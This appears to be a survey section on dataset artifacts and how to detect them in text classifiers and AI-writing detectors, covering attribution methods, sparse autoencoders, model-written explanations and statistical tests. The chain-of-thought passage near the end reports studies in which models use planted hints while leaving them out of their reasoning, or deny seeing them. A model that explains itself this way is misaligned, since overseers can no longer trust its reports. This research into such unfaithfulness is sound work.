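The size of the bonus also matters. Suppose 60% of readers choose the bold version when the content is identical. By the formula for reward models, the right bonus for bold type is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. A model with this bonus would score the bold version higher in every such pair, so it would look extremely biased in the 200-pair test even though its bonus matched readers' preferences.

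The difference becomes visible when the answers differ in content. If 70% of readers prefer answer B to answer A when neither has bold type, B should score ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher. Putting A in bold with a bonus of 0.41 reduces B's lead to 0.44. With a bonus of 2, A would score higher despite its weaker content. To tell a real preference from a bias, researchers would therefore have to measure how much quality readers will give up for a format and compare that with the trade-off in the reward model's scores.

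Even if a reward model's bonus for a feature is correct for the answers it was trained on, it can make a chat model worse if those answers were too few in kind. For example, if readers prefer three bold phrases to none, that doesn't show they would prefer thirty. If the reward model adds a little to the score for each bold phrase, training can push the chat model towards answers with more bold phrases than any that readers compared.

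## What token attributions and internal features reveal

A classifier outputs a label and a probability, neither of which shows what the prediction depended on. If a detector of machine-written fiction scores 99%, its developers still need to know whether it relies on the plot or on the quotation marks. They can use feature attribution, which scores each token by how much it contributed to the prediction. Software usually highlights tokens with higher scores in stronger colours. Developers can also look for recognisable features in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text.

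### Two ways to score a token

The simplest attribution method is occlusion. It removes a token, or replaces it with a neutral placeholder, and measures how the prediction changes:

score(t) = f(x) − f(x without t),

where f(x) is the probability of the predicted class for the text x. A positive score means that the token supported the prediction.

In the worked example with two cues, curly quotation marks multiplied the odds of a human author by 19 and flashbacks multiplied them by 4. A story with both had a 98.7% probability of being human. Removing all quotation marks would lower the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%, so the marks score 0.187. Removing the flashbacks would lower the odds to 19 to 1, or 95%, so the flashbacks score 0.037. Occlusion correctly ranks the quotation marks first.

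This calculation removes all the marks at once, but occlusion normally removes one token at a time. Suppose the model's prediction depends only on whether a story has any curly marks, and the story has 200 of them. Removing any one of them doesn't change the prediction, so every mark gets a score of zero. A developer would have to remove all the marks together to see the effect, and would probably do so only after suspecting them.

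Gradient methods score each token without removing anything. A language model represents a token as a list of several hundred numbers, called its embedding, and the gradient measures how quickly the output would change if each of these numbers changed slightly. The token's score is commonly the length of this gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components. If a model relies on quotation marks, the gradients for their embeddings should be long.

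A weakness of plain gradients is that they can become very small when the model is confident. In the worked example, the slope of the probability with respect to the quotation marks is

2.94 × p × (1 − p).

The gradient is 0.735 when the prediction is evenly split (p = 0.5) but only 0.038 when p = 0.987. A cue can therefore have a small gradient because it has already pushed p close to 1.

Integrated gradients address this problem by starting from a baseline, such as a text made up of placeholders, and moving towards the real text in small steps. The method averages the gradient over these steps and multiplies it by the total change in the token's embedding:

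score(t) = (embedding of t − baseline) · average gradient.

The token scores add up to the difference between the two predictions. In the worked example, if the baseline has neither cue and a probability of 50%, the quotation marks get 0.33 and the flashbacks get 0.16. But if 200 identical marks share the 0.33 equally, each gets less than 0.002. A word with a score of 0.01 would then rank above every quotation mark, although the marks together contribute far more to the prediction.

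### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what determined the prediction. Whether it makes sense to a reader is a poor test of this. If a detector classifies a story as human-written because of its curly quotation marks, a faithful attribution highlights the marks, which looks absurd because the detector's rule is absurd. An attribution that highlights a scene in which the heroine remembers her childhood would look sensible but hide the flaw in the rule.

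Attribution methods can also contradict each other. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review, classified with BERT, that contains the name "eastwood". Gradient length ranked the name as the most important token, two other methods ranked it as the least important, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model associated certain names with good reviews could have found evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

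### Tests with planted shortcuts

To find out which methods are faithful, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in three datasets: short film reviews, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They inserted invented tokens into copies of existing texts and labelled each copy according to its inserted tokens. These copies made each dataset 20% larger.

They tested three kinds of shortcut. In the first, a single token gave the label. In the second, the token gave the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens gave the label, and neither token was informative on its own.

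The researchers trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network, on each mixture. On test texts with the shortcut, these models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. The models trained on the mixtures must have relied on the planted tokens, so a faithful attribution should rank those tokens first. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for the long film reviews, where the top means first place for the single token and the first two places for the pairs. LIME, another common method, removes many random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions.

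| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token with context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token with context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
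| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Gradient length was clearly the best method for BERT, but it found only about half the tokens of the two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. A method that finds single-token shortcuts can also fail on pairs. The LSTM score for gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding, fell from 1.00 on single tokens to 0.35 on pairs.

Small technical choices mattered as much as the method. Using the mean of the gradient's components instead of its length reduced the score for BERT from 0.99 to 0.41, probably because positive and negative components cancel out. On single tokens in BERT, integrated gradients scored 0.99 with a baseline of mask tokens but only 0.28 with a baseline of padding tokens.

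These results come from one training run per model. The shortcuts were also easier to find than most real artifacts, because the planted tokens were new to the dataset, always matched the right label in the added texts, and never numbered more than two. A method that fails on these shortcuts would probably also miss real artifacts such as quotation marks in fiction, and even a successful one might miss them.

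### A test on more recent models

In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, BART-large and two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B to classify film reviews, news articles and software bug reports. They deleted the word with the highest attribution score and checked whether the predicted class changed. For all four models, occlusion found more influential words than integrated gradients or an attention-based method did.

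This comparison favours occlusion because the test nearly repeats the method. Occlusion picks the word whose removal changes the output most, and the test then deletes that word.

In a second experiment, a language model weakened or removed the chosen word while trying to keep the text's meaning, and automatic checks discarded texts that were unnatural or whose meaning had changed. The prediction changed in 4.63% of attempts when the word was chosen by occlusion and in 3.91% when it was chosen at random. The difference is statistically reliable but small, so attributions helped only a little to find errors of this type.

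Some individual cases are still informative. In one headline about European stocks, deleting "(AFP)", the abbreviation of a news agency, changed the predicted topic. The model was apparently using the article's source, much as the detectors trained on ISOT could use "(Reuters)". In the bug reports, deleting "bug" or "question" made BART-large misclassify them even when the rest of the text made the category clear.

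The largest of these models has about half a billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of today's leading chat models. We don't yet know how well attributions reveal shortcuts in models that large. Outsiders also can't compute gradients for a model available only through a website or API, so they have to use methods such as occlusion.

### Tracing a prediction to the training examples

An attribution for a single text doesn't show which training examples the model learned its rule from. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines token scores with a search for the most influential training examples. One can estimate an example's influence from how the prediction would change if the example had more weight in training, or from how similar its internal representation is to that of the text.

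Their method then looks for the tokens that make those examples influential, for example by taking the gradient of the influence with respect to each token of a training example. Finally, it counts how often each token ranks highest. Suppose a model labels the harmless tweet "yo! that's sick" as toxic. The search might return the training tweet "shut up!" with the exclamation mark highlighted, which would suggest the model has learned to associate exclamation marks with toxicity.

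Pezeshkpour and colleagues first tried the method on a known artifact. The task was to predict a reviewer's opinion from the text of an IMDB film review, and some reviews contain a rating such as "8/10" that reveals that opinion. They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that contained a rating. Deleting the rating changed 9% of the predictions, while replacing a rating r with 10 − r changed 34%. The model clearly used the ratings, though it often had enough other evidence to predict the opinion without them.

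They then checked how often each method listed a number from 1 to 10 among its top five tokens. Plain gradients did so for 64% of the test reviews and integrated gradients for 78%. The six combined methods ranged from 48% to 99%, so only some ways of combining the two kinds of attribution helped. The test also favored the methods, because every review contained the artifact. Researchers would have to guess what an unknown artifact is before they could build such a test set for it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is that it needs a suitable set of test examples.

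They also found a previously unreported artifact in a collection of 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or harmless. Among the tweets BERT misclassified, integrated gradients repeatedly highlighted the full stop, the colon, "@", "&", "you" and "the". The combined method highlighted "@", "!", "white", "trash", "you" and "is".

To test these leads, they replaced the tokens with a mask and counted how many predictions changed. Masking the colon changed 11.1% of them, "@" 10.5%, "!" 7.6% and "&" 7.1%, compared with an average of 1.8% for a random token. This is good evidence that the model was sensitive to punctuation, but it doesn't show that punctuation was special, since masking "the" changed 12.7%. Also, not every such token is clearly an artifact. In a tweet, "@" addresses another user, and direct address may really be more common in abuse.

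In a small user study, nine graduate students tried to identify artifacts that the researchers had planted in film reviews, such as a common adjective inserted into every positive review. With influential training examples alone, they found 3.7% of the artifacts and mostly gave up early. They found 31.6% with integrated gradients and 47.0% with the combined method. Even with the combined method, the students missed more than half of the artifacts, although they knew there was something to find and could test their guesses on the model.

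Some of the weaker results may be due to the settings used for the attribution methods. Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the components of the gradient, and their accuracy in finding planted single tokens in short film reviews was only 12% to 13%. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low accuracy to the averaging, which did badly when they tested it on BERT.

### Features inside a language model

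Attributions score the input tokens, while sparse autoencoders describe the activations inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller, separate network that learns to express each list of activations as a combination of a few directions, called latents, drawn from a large set. Many latents respond to something recognisable, such as references to women, and another language model can write a short description of each latent from texts where it is active.

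For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), researchers ran Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, on the texts of 113 classification tasks and recorded its activations at the last token of each text. One task was to distinguish human writing from that of ChatGPT-3.5. To find useful latents, they compared each latent's average activation in the two classes:

difference = |average in class 1 − average in class 2|.

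One latent separated the human and machine texts with a ROC-AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation rather than content. That led the researchers to check how the texts ended, and they found the artifact described earlier, with machine texts more often ending in a full stop and human texts in a space.

This artifact was easy to find because the researchers recorded activations only at the last token, so a difference in the last character directly affected all of their data. The same search might easily miss an artifact in the first line of a text.

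The discovery also didn't require the sparse autoencoder. The researchers trained an ordinary probe, a logistic regression on the raw activations, and ran it on about 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of general text. Its highest values were mostly on punctuation, such as a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark, which led to the same conclusion. Across the 113 tasks, probes built on latents had no consistent advantage over ordinary ones. Latents are still useful in practice because descriptions of many are already available online, and they can separate several cues that an ordinary probe combines into one score.

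The ordinary probe reached an AUC of 0.975 on the same task, so it probably used more information than the punctuation latent did. Retraining the probe on texts that all have the same ending would show how much of the 0.975 depends on the last character.

Neither the latent nor the probe shows what a working detector relies on, because Gemma was not a detector and the researchers used its activations only to compare the two classes. They found an artifact in the corpus, which a detector trained on that corpus may or may not learn.

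### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew which artifact to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know. They used only images (X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs) and added a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class.

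They counted a model as relying on the added signal if inserting it into other images changed the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time. Sound models had a rate below 10%. They then measured each attribution's visual similarity to an ideal one that highlights only the signal, with 1 meaning identical.

The attributions were useful when the user knew about the tag and looked at images containing it. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to the ideal attribution was between 0.65 and 0.81. But they also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. For the dog photographs, the similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for models that didn't, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that a model used it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for a user who knew about it.

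On images without the tag, attributions for the two kinds of model differed, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods do not alert users to an unknown signal. That seems right in practice, because users normally have no sound model for comparison, and a difference in the highlights would not point to a tag that is missing from the image.

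In one experiment, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model that classified dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
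|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Concept scores measure how strongly a prediction depends on a predefined concept, such as "hospital tag". Only participants who had both these scores and the warning rejected the faulty model. The highlights helped somewhat, since even without a warning, people who saw them rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one. But a median rating of 3 is neutral and would not stop anyone from using the model.

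*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare types of explanation when the spurious signal is unknown. According to its title, some "may be effective" at detecting that signal, so *Post hoc Explanations* does not settle the question. Both works leave open how well their results apply to text.

### Cues that no highlighted word can show

Highlighting tokens works well when the cue is one or two tokens, but some artifacts are relations between tokens. In natural language inference, for example, models often predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise. Highlighting every repeated word would be faithful, but it would colour almost all of the text, and a reader might not notice the repetition.

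In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found a similar problem that they could not have found by looking at single words. The most influential training examples for a question like "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?" tended to have the same form. To test whether the form mattered, they changed "the same as" to "different from", which should reverse every answer. Only 23% of the predictions changed.

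Style is distributed even more widely across words. The fake-news detector in Verma's experiments still scored 0.926 without its 1,000 strongest words. Such a model can assign small scores to hundreds of words without assigning a high score to any. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni discuss explaining the whole model instead of individual predictions. In one system that did this, people corrected obvious faults, such as gender bias, more successfully than subtle ones, such as a change in the type of product under review.

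A model's reliance on a missing character is even harder to detect, because attribution methods score only the tokens that are present. In the M4 abstracts, a text without a line break always came from a machine. If a model has learned this rule, occlusion can't remove the missing line break, and any highlights will fall on other tokens. To reveal the rule, a researcher can insert a line break and check whether the prediction changes.

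The tokeniser can also make a highlight misleading. RoBERTa uses one token for a full stop directly after a word and another for a full stop after a space. Many of the human answers in HC3 have that space, while the ChatGPT answers do not. When an attribution correctly highlights the first token, the reader sees an ordinary full stop and may conclude that the model counts sentences, or that ChatGPT prefers short ones, when the real cue is the missing space.

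In the line `"Don't go," she said.`, the comma and the closing quotation mark form a single token. If an attribution tool highlights that token, one reader may conclude that the model is responding to the author's rhythm and another that it recognises dialogue, although it may be responding only to the straight quotation mark. Two counterfactual edits would help to decide between these explanations. One changes the straight marks to curly ones and keeps the comma, and the other removes the comma and keeps the straight marks.

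Language models that describe latents make similar mistakes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, one latent identified texts about Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another was described as relating to mathematical and programming notation, yet it separated short texts from long ones perfectly. Even an accurate description can be too broad. A latent for "mentions of living rooms" identified the English phrase with an AUC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French.

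## When the model explains its decision in words

A chat model can also explain a verdict in ordinary sentences, which requires no access to gradients or activations. People already ask models for such judgements. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. According to Desai and colleagues, the magazine Granta, which had published the story, investigated by asking Claude whether AI had written it.

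Feature attribution scores depend on the computation behind the verdict, although they can mislead. A model generates a written explanation word by word, like any other text, and nothing in this process guarantees that the stated reasons match what determined the verdict. The explanation can therefore cite a cue that didn't affect the verdict or omit one that did.

Unlike highlighted tokens, a written explanation can describe something missing from the text. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named Joyce Carol Oates as the author of "Lost Child", a story in *The New Yorker*. One reason it gave was the lack of quotation marks around menacing speech.

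### A prompt that asks for evidence

Desai and colleagues asked their detectors to explain every verdict in detail. The prompt requires a numbered list of the text's major features. Each item has a one-sentence observation, the answer it points to, its strength (low, medium or high), an exact quotation and a reason. The detector then weighs the evidence in prose, names the deciding factor or factors, and gives its verdict last.

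When judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text, the detector assesses the ideas and prose separately. Ideas are what the author decided to say, such as the claims or events, and prose is the wording. If a person writes an article and a language model then rewrites it, the result has human ideas and AI prose.

The model gives its verdict last, when the explanation is already part of its input, so the explanation can influence the verdict. Desai and colleagues compared several prompts on about 5,500 documents, using GPT-6.1 Sol as the detector. On texts with human ideas and AI prose, asking for structured reasoning raised accuracy in judging the origin of the ideas from 84.2% to 94.8%. Accuracy in judging the prose of the same texts did not improve, going from 74.9% to 73.7%. Writing out the evidence apparently changed many verdicts about ideas, though the more detailed instructions may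 also have helped.

A reader can check some of the explanation directly, for instance by searching the text for the quotations. In a related experiment, where detectors had to identify who wrote peer reviews, Desai and colleagues extracted factual claims from the explanations. Gemini 4 Argon, with access to web search, judged that external evidence supported 95.9% of 5,414 claims. This suggests that the explanations are accurate, but not that they are faithful, because a detector could list true facts about a text and base its verdict on something else.

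### Mixed apostrophes and trailing spaces

Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a story about two brothers adrift in the Gulf to Gemini 3 Flash, with 40% confidence. Its stated deciding factor was the combination of aphoristic endings and "the mixed curly and straight apostrophes with trailing spaces". It added that the style alone could fit several models, but the formatting was much more specific to Gemini.

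Anyone with the original file can check whether the apostrophes and spaces are there. The claim that they are specific to Gemini is harder to check because it concerns other texts, which quotations from this story can't show. Fable 5.2 had no other stories to compare while answering, so it could draw only on what it had learned in training.

That training may have included the same collection of stories. This story came from StoryScope, which appeared in April 2026, and Fable 5.2's knowledge extends to June 2026. If the training data contained the released stories with the names of the models that wrote them, Fable 5.2 could have learned that trailing spaces go with Gemini 3 Flash in those files. It could have learned this whether the spaces came from Gemini or from a script that saved Gemini's output.

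The explanation therefore can't establish where the trailing spaces came from, but it suggests where to look. If the StoryScope files from the other four models have them too, a shared processing step is the likely cause. If only Gemini's files have them, they probably come from the model or from the service that delivered its output.

The explanation is also weak evidence that the formatting decided the verdict. Fable 5.2 always recognised Google's models, even in news articles unrelated to StoryScope, so the spaces may only have helped it choose the version. Researchers could test this by making the apostrophes uniform, deleting the spaces and asking Fable 5.2 again several times.

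### Changing every year to 2026

Desai and colleagues did run an experiment of this kind for another cue, the dates in a text. In 9.5% of its explanations of fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 used a date in the text as evidence that it predated today's language models. This is often reasonable, but it can fail when a model has rewritten an older article, because the model's prose presents a human's ideas and may keep the original dates.

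When Opus 5.5 argued from the date of texts with human ideas and AI prose, its accuracy about the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. The dates seem to have misled it, though it could also have misjudged the prose as human for other reasons and then mentioned the date in support.

This second effect could account for the whole drop, without any influence from the dates, if Opus 5.5 used the argument about seven times as often after judging the prose human as after judging it machine-written. This figure follows from Bayes' rule. An accuracy of 80.3% means odds of about 4.1 to 1 that the verdict is correct, and 35.4% means about 0.55 to 1, which is lower by a factor of 7.4. Such a difference in how often the model used the argument is quite possible, because an early date is an argument for a human author.

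To test whether the dates affected the verdicts, Desai and colleagues took 190 documents that mention a year and changed every year to 2026. They ran each detector on both versions. They also ran each one twice on the unchanged text, because a detector's answers vary somewhat from one run to the next. The table shows how many of the 190 verdicts changed.

| Detector | Ideas, new years | Ideas, rerun | Prose, new years | Prose, rerun |
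|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30 | 11 | 22 | 15 |

For the three strongest detectors, changing the years had no more effect than running the same prompt again. Opus 5.5 evidently cites dates more often than they affect its decisions.

The test has two limits. Changing the years in a document about an election or an old computer doesn't hide its age, and the researchers left the years in web addresses and research paper identifiers unchanged. The detectors may still have relied on how old a text seemed. The published figures also combine all 190 documents, so if Opus 5.5 used the date argument in only a few, an effect on those few could be too small to see.

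DeepSeek V4.1 Flash clearly did respond to the years. It changed 30 verdicts on ideas, 29 of them from human to AI. Most of these changes were mistakes because 150 of the 190 documents had human ideas, and accuracy fell from 84.7% to 69.5%. Its verdicts on prose also moved mainly towards AI, but accuracy rose slightly, from 68.9% to 71.6%, because 114 of the documents had AI prose. DeepSeek had apparently treated older years as a sign of a human author, although some of the effect could come from treating "2026" as a sign of AI.

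Desai and colleagues don't report how often DeepSeek mentioned dates in its explanations, so it's unclear whether readers could have noticed the problem. Readers of Opus 5.5's explanations would have seen dates mentioned, but the dates seem to have had little effect on its decisions.

An explanation that isn't faithful can still help to predict errors. Whatever the reason for the drop to 35.4%, a reader who sees the date argument applied to a text that a model may have rewritten has good reason to doubt a verdict that a human wrote it. Similarly, in the attempts to name peer reviewers, Fable 5.2 was right less often when its explanation discussed the form or layout of a review (a correlation of −0.36), and more often when it mentioned references to earlier research.

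### How far detectors agree on the evidence

If several detectors gave the same reasons for a verdict, that might seem to make the reasons more credible. Desai and colleagues compared explanations by Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon for up to 2,854 documents. Opus 5.5 also served as the judge. It grouped items from two explanations that made the same point, without seeing which answer each item supported. The agreement on evidence is

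2G / (2G + U),

where G is the number of groups and U is the number of items that only one explanation contains. If two explanations share six points and each has two more of its own, for example, the score is 12/16, or 0.75.

The judge then checked whether the two detectors interpreted each shared point the same way, and whether they named the same deciding factors. The score for deciding factors also runs from 0 to 1.

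| Question | Detectors | Same verdict | Same evidence | Same interpretation | Same deciding factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Opus 5.5 and Sol | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Ideas | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Ideas | Argon and Sol | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Prose | Opus 5.5 and Sol | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Prose | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
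| Prose | Argon and Sol | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The detectors almost always reached the same verdict and mostly pointed to the same evidence, but they agreed much less on which evidence was decisive. They may have reached their verdicts in different ways, or a text may contain so many signs of its origin that a detector can name almost any of them as the deciding one when asked. Comparing two runs of the same detector would help distinguish these explanations, but the study scored agreement only between different detectors.

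Two people checked the judge's work on 32 and 24 documents and mostly agreed with it. But they saw its groupings before giving their own opinions, so this check is weaker than independent grouping would have been.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the explanations are faithful. Language models are trained on much of the same text, including many discussions of how AI writes. Two detectors could both cite hedged assertions because both were trained on claims that AI writing is full of them. Desai and colleagues found that the cues in the explanations match earlier research on AI writing, but they describe them as cues that the models cite, not as reliable markers.

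### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

To measure how often models leave out a cue that did matter, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They then look only at the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and count how many of the explanations admit the hint:

admission rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers.

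Turpin and colleagues (2023) made this approach well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They studied chains of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. In one experiment, they created a small-scale formatting artifact by reordering the options in a prompt's solved examples so that the correct answer was always (A). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls the work the foundational demonstration that such cues can shift a model's answers considerably without being mentioned in its reasoning.

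Newer "reasoning models" write a long chain of thought before the reply that the user sees, and they seem to reveal more than ordinary chat models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared reasoning models from the Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek families with seven ordinary chat models. The reasoning models mentioned the cue more often than the ordinary models, which rarely did, but their rate varied widely from cue to cue. The cues included a professor's opinion, black squares and a wrong answer in a solved example.

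Responses that left out the cue also tended to be shorter. In pairs where only one response mentioned the cue, the other was shorter in 69% of cases for Gemini, 73% for DeepSeek and 82% for Qwen. Training that rewards short reasoning might therefore make models less likely to mention the cues they use, though the margins of error are wide.

Reasoning models still often leave out the hints they used. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested them with several kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of cases, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). When Chen, Benton and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model rely on hints more often, it didn't mention them more often. This experiment is especially relevant to dataset artifacts because the model learned to use the hints during training. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*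 reports that in some later tests, models used hints in a question but wrote that they saw none.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) put the hint into the reasoning itself, inserting a thought such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into a model's chain of thought and checking whether the expected item disappeared from the answer. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with the expected item fell from 99.7% to 26.4% when the inserted reason was extreme and to 43.6% when it was plausible, so the chain of thought clearly influenced the answer.

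The models' explanations seldom mentioned this influence. With extreme reasons, they mentioned it in 1.0% of cases for Qwen3-8B, 5.1% for DeepSeek R1 and 17.9% for the much larger Qwen3-235B. With plausible reasons, the rate rose to 14.2% for Qwen3-8B and 35.3% for DeepSeek R1. A model's explanation can therefore be unfaithful even to the reasoning it has just used.

### Objections to the hint tests

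The admission rate depends heavily on who or what judges whether an explanation mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* measured faithfulness with two automatic classifiers. A Claude Sonnet model gave an overall rate of 69.7%, and a classifier that combined text patterns with a second language model gave 82.6%. For hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user, the two rates differed by 43 percentage points.

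Gaps this large make it risky to compare rates between papers. Both figures in *Lie to Me* are far above the 39% for DeepSeek R1, but the papers used different questions, hints and classifiers, so these numbers don't show that models became more honest between 2025 and 2026.

*Lie to Me* found that models acknowledged hints more often in their chain of thought than in the final answer, so a user who sees only the answer gets a less complete account than someone who can read the full reasoning. Explanations like those in Desai and colleagues' study are part of the answer, so they may be incomplete in the same way.

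*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. Suppose a hint leads a model to consider option B first, and the model then finds a good argument for B. If it chooses B because of that argument, an explanation that gives only the argument is incomplete but not false.

This objection is fair, so a low admission rate doesn't prove that the stated reasons had no influence. The opposite error is also possible, because a model can repeat a hint without using it. For this reason, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used a language model to judge the explanations instead of searching for keywords. Its experiments used models with three to eight billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest ones.

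For finding artifacts, though, an incomplete explanation can be as unhelpful as a false one. If curly quotation marks push a detector towards a human author, but its explanation mentions only a real argument about the plot, its developers still need to know about the quotation marks because that cue will fail on the next corpus.

An artifact may also be harder for a model to report than a hint, which is a sentence in the prompt that the model can quote. A learned artifact is encoded in weights that training adjusted over thousands of examples, and the model has no access to those examples. It can detect curly quotation marks in a story, but it can't check that nearly all the human stories in its training data had them.

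## Testing a dataset and a model for artifacts

A model's explanation may omit an artifact that the model used, so developers have to test for artifacts directly. They need to check separately whether the corpus contains an artifact and whether a particular model uses it. For example, double spaces are a nearly perfect cue in the M4 abstracts, but a detector built on DeBERTa-v3 can't use them because its tokeniser discards repeated spaces.

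### Training on part of the input

The quickest test of a corpus is a partial-input baseline, which leaves out a part of the input that the task requires. Two examples are the hypothesis-only classifier that revealed the habits of SNLI's annotators and the classifier that used only the subject field of ISOT's articles.

Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained the transformer ELECTRA-Small on SNLI. It reached 89.4% accuracy with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. He argues that researchers should compare a model's accuracy with 61.6%, not with the 33.3% expected from guessing. This is sensible because only the remaining 28 points show that the premise helped. However, a model that reasons about both sentences but often makes mistakes could score 50%, so his claim that a score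 between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations doesn't follow.

A low score on partial input doesn't prove that a dataset is free of artifacts. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) credits this point to Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019). One reason is that an artifact can be a relation between two parts of the input, such as a hypothesis repeating words from the premise. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't detect that repetition.

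The same can happen with punctuation. Suppose half the human stories in a corpus have curly quotation marks and apostrophes, and the other half have straight ones. Half the machine stories have curly quotation marks with straight apostrophes, and the other half have the reverse. A classifier given only the quotation marks, or only the apostrophes, can't distinguish the classes, because each mark is curly in 50% of both. A classifier given both can be right every time by checking whether their styles match.

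### A statistical test for single features

A partial-input baseline shows that information leaks but not which features carry it. Gardner and colleagues test each feature separately with the formula

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

Here n is the number of texts with the feature, p is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the feature were unrelated to the label. The denominator is the standard error, which measures how much p typically varies by chance.

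Suppose a corpus has equally many human and machine stories. A dash with spaces around it occurs in 400 of them, and machines wrote 260 of these. Then p = 0.65, p₀ = 0.5, and the standard error is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, so

z = 0.15 / 0.025 = 6.

If the dash were unrelated to the label, a value this high would occur about once in a billion tests.

The threshold for z has to depend on the number of tests. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words from SNLI. If they had accepted every result with a probability below 1%, about 280 words would have passed by chance for each label. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests and raises the required z to about 4.96. A researcher who tests only ten punctuation marks against two labels needs a z of about 3.29.

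They removed punctuation before running the test, so their list of suspicious words in SNLI can't show whether punctuation marks are artifacts. Anyone who applies the method to fiction has to keep the punctuation.

The test also assumes that the texts are independent, which is often untrue of fiction. If the 400 texts are excerpts from 20 books, and each book uses spaced dashes throughout, the researcher has observed only 20 choices. Thirteen of 20 books is still 65%, but z falls to 1.34, which could easily be chance. It is safer to count books, or publishers when house style determines the dash.

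A high z also doesn't mean that a feature predicts the label well. In a large corpus, even a slight imbalance is enough to produce a high z, so researchers need to look at p as well.

### Scores that rank words

Other methods rank features by a score instead of testing them. Pointwise mutual information, which Gururangan and colleagues used, ignores how often a word occurs, so a word that occurs only once gets the highest possible score for its label. Local mutual information corrects this by multiplying the score by the number of times the word and label occur together, but it then ranks very common words near the top.

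Román Jaimes proposes a compromise that uses the logarithm of this number:

score = log(count of word with label) × log(P(label | word) / P(label)).

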